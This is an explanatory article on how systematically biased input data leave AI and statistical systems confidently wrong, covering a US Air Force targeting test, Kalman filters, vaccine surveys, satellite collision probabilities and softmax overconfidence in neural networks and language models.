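# Calibration of AI confidence when input data are systematically biased

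## What a confidence score claims and how input data become biased

Many AI systems attach a confidence score, which is a probability or rating, to each of their answers. For example, a system might report with 90% confidence that a photograph shows a missile launcher, or with 70% confidence that a patient has pneumonia. Calibration is the agreement between these scores and the share of answers that are correct. A system computes the score from the same input data as the answer, with no separate check on those data, so an error in the data can make the answers wrong while the confidence scores stay high.

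The US Air Force ran into this in a test of an experimental target-recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a December 2021 article in Defense One, reports the account of Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The program first did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a second sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", while its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data the Air Force had given it rather than the algorithm.

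Simpson gave these figures aloud and only roughly, probably at an intelligence conference. A military photo caption, DVIDS's *Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, USAF Delivers Remarks at DoDIIS21* (2021), records him speaking there on Monday 6 December. The Air Force does not appear to have published a test report, so it is unclear how many images the testers used, how well the program had done with the first sensor, and whether 90% was an average over all its answers. Military Times repeated the two numbers in 2026, citing only Defense One, but wrote of "real conditions" where Defense One had described a test.

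The second sensor changed the instrument, the angle and the number of missiles, so the test cannot show which change lowered accuracy. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested the effect of angle separately. He trained neural networks to tell forty types of civilian vehicle apart in radar images, keeping the amount of training data fixed and varying how steeply the radar pointed down. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A change of angle can evidently reduce accuracy about as much as Simpson described. Shaya recorded no confidence scores, so his experiment cannot corroborate the 90% figure.

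### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

A system is calibrated if a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p are right. Of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. If Simpson's 90% applied to every answer, 90 of every 100 answers should have been right, but about 25 were.

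Guo and colleagues' formula takes the probability over a particular distribution of inputs and true answers, meaning a particular population of cases. A score is therefore calibrated only with respect to a population. The Air Force program could have been well calibrated on the first sensor's images and badly miscalibrated on the second's with no change to its code.

Checking calibration also requires ground truth, which is the actual state of the world, established independently of the system's inputs. The testers could calculate the 25% only because they had ground truth. Someone using the same program in the field would have seen the 90% and had nothing to compare it with. Where ground truth is available, researchers can summarize the mismatch with measures such as expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy across groups of similar scores.

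Calibration differs from accuracy. A program that is right 55% of the time and always reports 55% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. Programs that are accurate but poorly calibrated are also common. Guo and colleagues compared an older 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on the same set of images. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

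Calibration also does not guarantee that right answers score higher than wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, imagine a system that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help identify the errors. Scores can also separate right answers from wrong ones while being poorly calibrated, as *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) points out. Simpson's two figures do not rule out that the Air Force program gave 0.96 to each right answer and 0.88 to each wrong one. With a quarter of the answers right, the average confidence would still be 90%, yet an analyst who discarded everything below 0.92 would have kept only correct identifications.

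*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) sets out the usual measure of ranking, which is how often a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one across all such pairs. Ties count half, and uninformative scores give 0.5. Yona and colleagues find that language models answering factual questions mostly have values between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulate a well-calibrated model with a ranking value of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To lower the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers, the operator would also have to withhold 52% of the correct ones. At a ranking value of 0.85, the figure is still about 28%.

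### Noise and systematic bias

Systematic bias is an error that pushes data in the same direction each time, so averaging does not remove it. Noise is random error, which averages out as readings accumulate. For example, a hospital thermometer's readings may scatter by a few tenths of a degree around the patient's true temperature, and averaging many readings reduces this error. If the thermometer also reads half a degree high, the average will still include that half-degree error, no matter how many readings it includes.

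Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, make the same distinction between systematic distortion and random error that balances out on average. They add that the statistical sense of "bias" does not cover all the harms people use the word for, such as unlawful discrimination. The statistical sense is the relevant one for confidence scores. The JCGM, the international committee responsible for the vocabulary of measurement, counts an error as systematic even if it varies, as long as it varies predictably. In a note to its definition, the committee adds that a systematic error and its causes can be unknown, and that a correction can compensate only for a known error. The nurse could discover the thermometer's half-degree error by checking it against a second instrument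 of known quality, but not by taking more readings with the same thermometer.

### Five ways in

The simplest way input data become biased is through a **sensor with a constant offset**, like the thermometer. A program that uses its readings to screen for infection will classify slightly too many patients on that ward as feverish every day.

An **outdated record** was correct when someone made it but is wrong by the time the system reads it. A targeting database may still list a building as barracks years after it became a clinic, and looking up the entry again returns the same mistake. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that the school in Minab, Iran, hit by a missile in 2026 had been part of a military compound until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016.

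A **sample that leaves out part of the population** causes harm that is harder to see, because each item in it may be accurate. Shaya deliberately created such a gap by training networks on images of thirty vehicle types at both a shallow and a steep angle, and images of ten other types at the shallow angle only. He then tested the networks at the steep angle. They identified the ten neglected types correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had steep-angle images in training. They mistook neglected vehicles for one of the thirty well-covered types 89.5% of the time. He tentatively suggests that the networks had learned to treat the steep angle itself as a sign that a vehicle belonged to one of those thirty types. Accuracy on the thirty was 69%, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a gap.

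Training labels can introduce bias when they record a proxy for what the system is meant to predict. Suppose a hospital trains a model to find its sickest patients, using last year's bills as labels on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat. Patients who could not get treatment have low bills however ill they were. The model learns to predict bills, and may do so very well. When it reports 80% confidence that a patient is low-risk, it may be right 80% of the time about cost but much less often about illness.

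**Deliberate deception** differs from the others in that somebody chooses the error. A plywood launcher with a heater inside can look like a working one on an infrared camera. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI, Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish attacks that mislead a system during operations, for instance with spoofed sensor data, from attacks that corrupt its training data beforehand. Before Simpson spoke, the Air Force's intelligence chief had already warned that the service needed to prepare better for adversaries who might corrupt training data, as Defense One reported in *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force’s Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2021).

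### When bias is also a distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. The second Air Force sensor produced such a shift by supplying the overhead view, which the training sample had left out. The bias was in that sample, and nothing in Simpson's account suggests that the sensor was faulty.

A thermometer that slips out of adjustment after training also causes a shift, as does a decoy that resembles nothing in the training data. An outdated record is an unusual kind of shift because the facts have changed but the entry looks the same as when it was correct.

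Proxy labels cause no shift between the training data and the data the model sees in use. The hospital's old and new bills come from the same patients and the same billing habits, so the model's predictions will match held-back records, and its scores may even look well calibrated. Corrupted training data can go unnoticed in the same way if the test data come from the same corrupted pool, although clean data in use would then differ from both.

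If the thermometer read half a degree high throughout training and still does, there is no shift, and the effect of the error depends on how the diagnoses were made. If they came from laboratory tests, the model has learned what this thermometer's readings mean, and the offset does no harm. If the staff diagnosed fever using the same thermometer, the labels contain the error too, and training will not remove it.

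A bias in the training data can also make a model look accurate until it is tested on different data. In another of Shaya's experiments, networks trained on two simple scenes recognised 96.8% of held-back images from those scenes but 22.8% of images from three new ones. He then trained networks on images with the vehicle blacked out, leaving only the background. They still identified the right vehicle in 75.6% of images from the familiar scenes, but in 6.9% from the new ones. Networks trained on the vehicle alone recognised 30.8% of images from the new scenes, more than the networks trained on whole images, which means that relying on the background had made the whole-image networks less accurate there. A developer who tested only on the familiar scenes would not have detected this problem.

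### Where the score reaches a person

In military and medical use, a confidence score usually comes through a decision support system, software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a military version might work. The system combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts, and gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and a commander authorises one. They object that the system has determined the available options before any person looks at them. By then, a biased input has affected the order of the list as well as the confidence levels.

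Personnel lower in the chain of command may see less information. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, criticises current military displays for often showing a single confidence score and a recommended action. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, by Daniel Eichler and Ronald Thompson, imagines a soldier whose small drone has found three men a kilometre away. His tablet shows a 59% chance that they are hostile and lets him investigate further, hand the track to a larger aircraft, or coordinate a strike. Eichler and Thompson worry that one soldier will read 59% as a coin toss and another as a near certainty, but they assume the number is sound. If the software was trained on data from the wrong villages or the wrong season, even a soldier who understands probability will be reasoning from a false figure.

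Proposals for handling such scores differ. One is for developers to recalibrate the score, adjusting it after training so that it matches observed accuracy. Another is to rely on a score only under conditions in which the system has been tested. Shaya, for example, advises passing an image to an analyst when its angle is far from any in the reference library. Eichler and Thompson would rely on people trained to question the score, with technical specialists available to help. The most restrictive proposal is to keep these systems out of some decisions, whatever confidence they report.

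## Why more biased data can make an estimate more certain

More readings could not remove the hospital thermometer's half-degree error, but they would still shrink a system's reported uncertainty. The estimate would therefore look more certain without being any closer to the truth.

The reason is a standard piece of algebra. If someone repeats a measurement procedure many times, then

average squared error = variance + bias²

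Variance is the spread of the estimates around their own average, and bias is the distance from that average to the truth. For the mean of n readings, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ and the same offset b, this becomes

average squared error = σ²/n + b²

Only the first term contains n. The stated uncertainty is usually based on that term alone, because the scatter among readings can be used to estimate σ but not b.

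Suppose a sensor measures the position of a fixed object along a line. Its noise has a standard deviation of 10 metres, and a constant bias adds 30 metres to every reading. The software averages the readings to estimate the position, then reports the estimate's standard deviation and its confidence that the object is within 10 metres of the estimate.

| Readings | Stated standard deviation | Typical actual error | Stated confidence (within 10 m) | How often that is true |
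|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 31.6 m | 68% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 5 m | 30.4 m | 95% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 1 m | 30.0 m | over 99.99% | practically never |

After 100 readings, the estimate differs from the true position by 30 times its stated standard deviation. A single reading is less misleading, because its 95% interval extends about 20 metres either way and includes the true position about 15% of the time.

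### The Kalman filter

Navigation and tracking systems often use a Kalman filter, a procedure that keeps a running estimate and a variance, and revises both when a reading arrives. Noack, Sijs and colleagues, in *Treatment of Dependent Information in Multisensor Kalman Filtering and Data Fusion*, give the general equations. For a position along a line, each cycle has four steps:

1. Predict where the object is now from a model of its motion, and add an allowance Q for unpredictable movement to the variance P.
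2. Calculate the gain, K = P/(P + R), where R is the noise variance that the engineers have assumed for the sensor.
3. Move the estimate towards the reading: new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction).
4. Reduce the variance: new P = (1 − K) × P.

For the fixed object, Q is zero and R is 10² = 100. If nothing is known beforehand, P is 100 after the first reading. At the second reading, K is 100/(100 + 100) = 1/2 and P falls to 50. At the third, K is 1/3 and P falls to 33. At the hundredth, K is 1/100 and P is 1, which gives a stated standard deviation of 1 metre, the same as for the average of the hundred readings.

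The reading enters only at step 3. The gain and the variance depend on P, Q and R, so an engineer could calculate every stated uncertainty before switching on the sensor. The stated uncertainty would be 1 metre whether the offset was zero, 30 metres or 3 kilometres.

When the motion and the measurements follow linear equations, a Kalman filter's stated uncertainty does not depend on the readings at all. Common nonlinear versions recalculate their equations around the current estimate, so the readings do affect the stated uncertainty, but an offset may not raise it. Engineers can also watch the gaps between readings and predictions, but an offset present from the start shifts both equally, so the gaps do not change.

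A small variance also makes the filter slow to recover. *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter* (Welch and Bishop, 2004) explains that new measurements get less weight as the variance P approaches zero. Suppose a technician removes the 30-metre offset after the hundredth reading. After another 100 accurate readings, the estimate is still 15 metres out, with a stated standard deviation of 0.7 metres. If the object were moving, Q would stop the variance from shrinking towards zero and the filter would recover faster. Its stated uncertainty would still depend on the engineers' assumptions about noise and movement.

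### Treating the offset as an uncertainty

Zanetti and Bishop point out in *Kalman Filters with Uncompensated Biases* that the Kalman filter rests on an assumption of white noise, meaning errors that are unrelated from one reading to the next. Real sensor errors often look more like white noise plus a constant. The standard remedy is to have the filter estimate the constant along with the position. This can work if the data contain something that separates the two, such as a sighting of a landmark at a known position. The 100-reading example contains nothing of this kind, because an object at 100 metres with a 30-metre offset produces the same readings as one at 130 metres with no offset.

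Adding a second sensor may not solve the problem. Serakos, Gray and Youssef (2008), in *Topics in Mitigating Radar Bias*, consider two radars tracking the same ballistic missile. Subtracting one radar's measured position for the missile from the other's cancels the true position and leaves only the difference between the two biases. They estimate the individual biases as the smallest pair that would produce this difference, weighted by how much bias they expect from each radar. Suppose two radars measure along the same line, with offsets of 30 and 20 metres and equal weights. The difference is 10 metres, so the method assigns them offsets of +5 and −5. After the correction, the radars agree, but both are still off by 25 metres.

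When the data cannot reveal the offset, engineers can use a "consider" filter, which the engineer Stanley Schmidt developed in the 1960s. It includes the offset as an unknown with an average of zero and a variance B that the engineers choose. The filter takes account of how the offset could affect the position estimate, but readings never reduce B. For the fixed object,

stated variance = R/n + B

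If the engineers think the offset has a standard deviation of 20 metres, B is 400. The stated standard deviation is then 22.4 metres after one reading and 20.02 metres after 100. The actual error of 30 metres is about 1.5 times the second figure, which is not surprising.

Assuming noisier readings does not have the same effect. Raising R from 100 to 500 also gives 22.4 metres after one reading, but the figure falls to 2.2 metres after 100 readings because the filter averages out the extra uncertainty as if it were noise.

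The consider filter does not move the estimate closer to the object. Its stated uncertainty is only as good as the 20-metre figure, which has to come from a laboratory calibration, past experience or a guess. If the engineers had entered 2 metres instead, the filter would have reported 2.2 metres. The method is still in use. *Flight-Ready Precise and Robust Carrier-Phase GNSS Navigation Software for Distributed Space Systems* (Low, Bell and D'Amico, 2025) uses a consider filter in software that navigates groups of satellites.

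### The vaccine surveys of 2021

In a survey, bias can come from who answers. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys that asked American adults between January and May 2021 whether they had received a Covid-19 vaccine. The Delphi–Facebook survey recruited active Facebook users. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey contacted people by text message and email. Axios–Ipsos, by far the smallest, used a panel recruited by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none.

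Their benchmark was the count of first doses that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled from state and local offices, including later corrections for late reports. None of the surveys had used the CDC's count to adjust its results, so the count could serve as an independent check. The count might have been slightly wrong, so Bradley and colleagues also calculated the errors assuming it was up to 5% too high or too low.

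| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | Range if the benchmark was 5% out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 14–20 points |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points | 11–17 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points | 1–7 points |

Delphi–Facebook, the largest survey, had the largest error and the narrowest margin of error. By the standard formula, its 95% interval extended only about a quarter of a percentage point either way. The Household Pulse intervals missed the benchmark in almost every wave. The Axios–Ipsos intervals were much wider and included the benchmark in 10 of 11 waves.

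Bradley and colleagues break the error down with a formula developed by one of them, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

total error = data quality defect × data scarcity × problem difficulty

or, in symbols, ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ. The data quality defect, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being vaccinated and having an answer in the data. With perfectly accurate answers, it measures how unrepresentative the respondents are. Data scarcity depends on the number of responses n and the population N. Problem difficulty, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, which for a yes-or-no question is largest, at 0.5, when people are evenly split.

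A very small correlation can cause a large error. With 250,000 responses from about 255 million adults, the scarcity term is about 32. If about half of adults are vaccinated, a correlation of just 0.01 gives an error of 0.01 × 32 × 0.5, or 16 percentage points. Recruiting more people from the same unrepresentative source would not reduce the error, because the correlation would rise enough to offset the fall in the scarcity term.

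The formula also gives an effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample with the same average squared error. For a correlation of 0.01, it is about 10. Bradley and colleagues, who also accounted for the survey's weighting, calculated that Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size in April 2021 was below 10. A pollster who had asked ten random people would have reported a margin of error of about 30 points.

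Delphi–Facebook overestimated vaccination partly because it did not adjust for education or race. Adults without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But Household Pulse adjusted for both and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence, which neither survey adjusted for, also mattered.

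Delphi–Facebook's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so its comparisons over time were wrong as well as its estimates of levels. Its organisers had urged caution about the levels but had meant the survey for comparisons across time, places and groups. A small sample doesn't guarantee good data either, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the benchmark.

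### Counting one report several times

Data can also seem more plentiful than they are because several items have the same origin. Suppose an analyst thinks a building is equally likely to be a command post or not, and then receives three reports saying that it is. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning that it is four times as probable if the building is a command post as if it is not. If the reports are independent, the analyst multiplies the ratios (4 × 4 × 4) and gets odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. If all three are copies of one record, only the first counts, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the analyst should be only 80% confident.

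Noack and colleagues describe how this mistake can occur in sensor networks. Sensor A sends its data to B and C. To save bandwidth, each combines the data with its own measurements and sends only the result to D. Both results contain A's data, but D cannot detect the overlap and may count the data twice. Two trackers can also have related errors without exchanging any data, for instance if they started from the same estimate.

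The offset in the 100-reading example causes much the same problem. The noise differs from reading to reading, but all 100 readings share the same 30-metre error.

If a network keeps track of which data went into which estimate, it can remove the overlap exactly. Noack and colleagues warn that such records are often too expensive to keep. A cautious alternative is covariance intersection, which combines two estimates without any knowledge of how their errors are related. For two estimates with variances A and B, the combined variance C is given by

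1/C = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make the combined uncertainty as small as possible. If both estimates have a standard deviation of 10 metres, treating them as independent would give 7.1 metres. Covariance intersection leaves the figure at 10, since the second estimate might be a copy of the first.

Covariance intersection can still help when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose one sensor is accurate to 10 metres east–west and 50 metres north–south, and another is accurate to 50 metres east–west and 10 metres north–south. The combined estimate is accurate to about 14 metres in both directions, compared with just under 10 if the sensors were known to be independent.

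Noack and colleagues note that if neither input understates its own average squared error, the combined figure won't understate it either, however the two estimates are related. But a biased input usually does understate its error. If two trackers have both been using the sensor with the 30-metre offset, and both report an uncertainty of 1 metre, covariance intersection will also report 1 metre.

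### Bayesian updating when the model omits the bias

Bayesian updating means starting with a prior probability and revising it with each piece of evidence, as the analyst did with the three reports. The revised probability is the posterior. A model that leaves out a possible offset in effect gives "the offset is zero" a prior probability of 100%, which no evidence can lower.

Biased readings can produce high confidence in the wrong answer very quickly. Suppose the object is at building A, and building B is 40 metres away in the direction of the sensor's offset. The readings scatter around a point 30 metres from A and 10 metres from B. With 10 metres of noise, a reading at that point is about 55 times as probable if the object is at B. Starting from even odds, one such reading gives 98% confidence in the wrong building, and three raise the odds in its favour to more than 160,000 to 1.

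The statistician Robert Berk proved a general result in 1966. When every version of a model is wrong, the posterior concentrates, under fairly broad conditions, on the version whose predictions come closest to the true distribution of the data. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the data and the probability the model gives them. If x is the object's true position and θ a candidate position, the divergence in the 100-reading example is

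(θ − x − 30)² / (2 × 10²)

The divergence is zero when θ is 30 metres beyond the object, so the posterior concentrates there. At that point the model predicts the distribution of new readings from the same sensor exactly, even though its estimate of the position is wrong. Even a prior centred on the true position, with a standard deviation of 50 metres, pulls the estimate back by only about a centimetre after 100 readings.

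Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart showed in 2012 that, under suitable conditions, the posterior of a wrong model narrows into a bell curve as data accumulate, just as a correct model's does. The curve's width need not match how much the estimate actually varies from sample to sample, so a 95% interval may include even the best-fitting wrong value less than 95% of the time.

Including an offset of unknown size in the model helps keep the posterior from becoming too narrow. The readings then determine only the sum of position and offset, and the prior determines how to divide it between them. With the consider filter's 20-metre offset uncertainty and no prior information about the position, the posterior standard deviation again stays near 20 metres. The result still depends on choosing a reasonable prior for the offset. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) notes more generally that posterior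 probabilities are guaranteed to be reliable over repeated use only when the prior is correct.

### Satellite collisions and the false confidence theorem

Satellite operators have met a different problem, in which worse data raise the stated confidence that a satellite is safe. This can happen whether or not the data are biased. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) attributes the uncertainty in its analysis to random tracking errors.

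When two objects are due to pass close together, operators estimate the distance by which they will miss and calculate the probability that the true distance is less than their combined radius, R. If the estimated miss distance is zero and the position uncertainty is S in each direction, then

stated confidence in safety = exp(−R²/2S²)

If the best estimate is a head-on collision, a combined radius of 20 metres and an uncertainty of 20 metres give 61% confidence that the satellite is safe. Raising the uncertainty to 200 metres raises that confidence to 99.5%, so tracking that is ten times worse makes the satellite appear much safer.

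A collision requires the true separation to fall inside a circle of radius 20 metres. As the uncertainty grows, the same total probability spreads over a larger area, and less of it falls inside the circle. The probability of no collision rises by the same amount, because the two must add up to 100%. Researchers call this probability dilution. Balch and colleagues note that the calculation would make sense if the satellites' paths were really random, for instance because a tumbling satellite had fired its thruster in an unknown direction, but poor tracking data do not change a satellite's path.

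The false confidence theorem is a more general result about the continuous probability distributions that statisticians usually derive from data. For any level of confidence and any frequency below 100%, some false statement will receive at least that much confidence at least that often. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that it almost always contains very little probability. The statement that the value lies outside this region is false, but it receives nearly all the probability.

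Many of the false statements this produces are of no practical interest. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, accepts that the theorem shows only that such statements exist, and that this is partly why most statisticians have not taken it very seriously. He also shows that the problem affects a class of statements including many of the form "the true value lies outside this convex region". "The satellites will miss" has that form. In one of his two-dimensional examples, the false claim that a point is farther from the origin than it is always receives more than 60% confidence.

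In *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016), Martin says that false confidence is not a concern when real prior information is available. If the true positions of passing objects are spread evenly over the area, the 99.5% is calibrated. Of every 1,000 passes for which the operator sees that figure, about 995 will be harmless and five will be collisions.

Operators usually judge these probabilities against a threshold. NASA's collision-assessment team treated any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk, according to Balch and colleagues, who calculated how often this threshold would catch a real head-on collision. It would catch 91% of them when the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius, 65% at twenty times, and none beyond about 34 times. For a combined radius of 20 metres, that limit is about 675 metres. Tracking uncertainties are usually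 hundreds of metres, and can reach kilometres for predictions more than a week ahead.

*Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of 10,000 noisy predictions for two objects that were certain to collide. The objects had a combined radius of 10 metres, and the uncertainty was 100 metres. In 2% of the predictions, the calculated collision probability was below 1 in 10,000, a common threshold for ignoring a pass. An operator who assumed that the threshold was the risk of wrongly ignoring a collision would have underestimated that risk by a factor of 200.

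Carpenter and colleagues also show how random errors can produce bias. Errors in the predicted position average out, but they make the predicted miss distance too large on average, because when two objects are on course to collide, an error in any direction makes the predicted distance greater than zero. In their simulation, the true miss distance was zero and the typical prediction was about 140 metres. *Space Oddity?* (2021) likewise finds that the standard collision probability tends to be too low.

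The proposed alternatives test whether the data can rule out a collision. Balch and colleagues would have operators manoeuvre whenever the regions of uncertainty around the two objects overlap. Carpenter and colleagues would treat a pass as safe only if the observed data would be very improbable in a collision. If the estimated miss distance is zero, their test provides no evidence of safety, whether the uncertainty is 20 metres or 200. Such tests can raise more alarms when tracking is poor, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are costly and already make up the vast majority of cases in which operators prepare to act. The tests also depend on a correct description of the tracking errors. If the stated uncertainty is 20 metres but the data have an unnoticed offset of 300 metres, a real collision could lie 15 standard deviations from the prediction, and the operator would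 dismiss it.

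## Why neural networks and language models stay confident on distorted inputs

A Kalman filter's uncertainty estimate comes largely from noise values that engineers choose in advance, whereas a neural network computes its confidence from the input itself. A distorted input could therefore, in principle, lower the network's confidence. Whether this happens depends on how the network turns the input into scores and the scores into a probability.

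### From scores to probabilities

A neural network that classifies images ends by calculating a score for each possible answer. The scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax formula converts them into probabilities that add up to 100%:

confidence in answer k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the score for answer k, and K is the number of possible answers. With two answers, the confidence depends only on the difference d between their scores:

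confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

When a network chooses between two answers, a difference of 0 between their scores gives 50% confidence, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Inputs with a difference of 0 form the decision boundary, where the network switches from one answer to the other. Moving an input further from the boundary raises the confidence, whether or not the training data included anything like it.

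Suppose a classifier tells missile launchers from trucks by length alone, and its score for "launcher" minus its score for "truck" equals the length in metres minus 8. It is 88% confident that a 10-metre vehicle is a launcher, and 98% confident for a 12-metre one. Even if nothing in the training data was longer than 12 metres, it would be over 99.999% confident that a 20-metre barge is a launcher.

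Suppose a faulty range finder doubles every length. Given the correct length, the model is 73% confident that a 7-metre truck is a truck. Given the doubled length of 14 metres, it wrongly classifies the truck as a launcher, with 99.8% confidence.

The formula works better at 8 metres, where launchers and trucks may have been equally common in the training data, in which case 50% would be the right answer. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites several earlier warnings about softmax, including a 2020 paper in which van Amersfoort and colleagues write that softmax can reliably capture only this kind of ambiguity in the data. It does not reliably detect inputs that are unlike anything in the training set.

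### Far from the training data

The best-known proof that confidence can grow in this way is several years old. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built on the ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Their argument has four steps:

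1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every score is a linear function of the input.
2. If someone multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that region the scores change at constant rates. Unless two answers have exactly the same rates, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit.
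4. The softmax confidence therefore approaches 100%.

This holds for almost every direction away from the data. The common recalibration method of dividing all the scores by a constant cannot prevent it, because the gap between the scores still grows without limit. Hein and colleagues also show that softmax is not the only cause. In another type of network, whose scores shrink with distance from the training examples, confidence far from the data is spread almost evenly over the possible answers.

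The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so it does not directly cover images, although Hein and colleagues note that the same technique can produce confident errors on images too. A blood-test result that is a thousand times too large because someone entered it in the wrong unit comes closer to the theorem's conditions.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes. In ReLU networks, the extra class dominates the others as inputs move away from the training data.

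Layer normalisation is a common component that rescales the values inside a network to a standard average and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such layer keeps a network's expected output within a fixed limit, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit as inputs move further away. The proof covers infinitely wide networks, but small real ones behaved similarly in the paper's experiments.

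Ziomek and colleagues studied networks that predict quantities, so their result does not directly cover softmax confidence. Even a limit on the scores would not guarantee low confidence. If the difference between two scores levelled off at 6, confidence would level off at 99.8%.

*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes a widely used remedy for overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, which is to train the network to give low confidence on stand-ins for such inputs, such as noise, corrupted images or pictures from an unrelated collection. How well this works for a particular distortion probably depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble it.

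### Shortcut features

Many biased inputs closely resemble the training data. A temperature reading that is half a degree too high is still an ordinary temperature, and an outdated database entry looks like any other entry. Methods that lower confidence on unusual-looking inputs would therefore not lower it on these.

Each layer of a neural network can discard information, so an unfamiliar input can produce nearly the same final-layer values as a familiar one. Softmax then gives the two inputs nearly the same confidence. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Pearce and colleagues that this overlap causes more failures of softmax confidence than the growth of confidence far from the training data does.

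Shortcut features are one source of such overlap. They predict the right answer in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. Shaya's radar networks used the background as a shortcut. The softmax formula shows how such a feature can affect confidence.

Suppose most launchers in a set of training images stood on concrete pads and most trucks did not. The network learns to add 4 to the score difference in favour of "launcher" when it detects a pad and to subtract 4 when it detects open ground. The vehicle's shape adds or subtracts only 2.

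| Image | Pad or ground | Shape | Score difference | Answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher on a pad | +4 | +2 | +6 | Launcher, 99.8% |
| Launcher on a pad, vehicle blurred beyond recognition | +4 | 0 | +4 | Launcher, 98% |
| Truck on a pad | +4 | −2 | +2 | Launcher, 88% |
| Launcher on open ground | −4 | +2 | −2 | Truck, 88% |

The blur removes all the evidence about the vehicle, but the confidence falls by less than two points because the pad is still visible. Most of the confidence remains when a distortion leaves the shortcut intact. Snow that hid the pad but left the launcher visible would lower the confidence more, from 99.8% to 88%.

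### Kinds of confidence in language models

Language models also use softmax, which gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers get confidence scores from language models in several ways.

**Token probabilities** are the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. They measure how likely the wording was, which is only indirectly related to whether the answer is true. They are also hard to interpret if the model writes out its reasoning first. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) notes that once the reasoning contains a phrase such as "the answer should be C", the probability of C in the final answer is no longer a fair measure.

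**Agreement among repeated answers** is the share of answers that match when a model is asked the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words. If nine out of ten answers match, the score is 90%.

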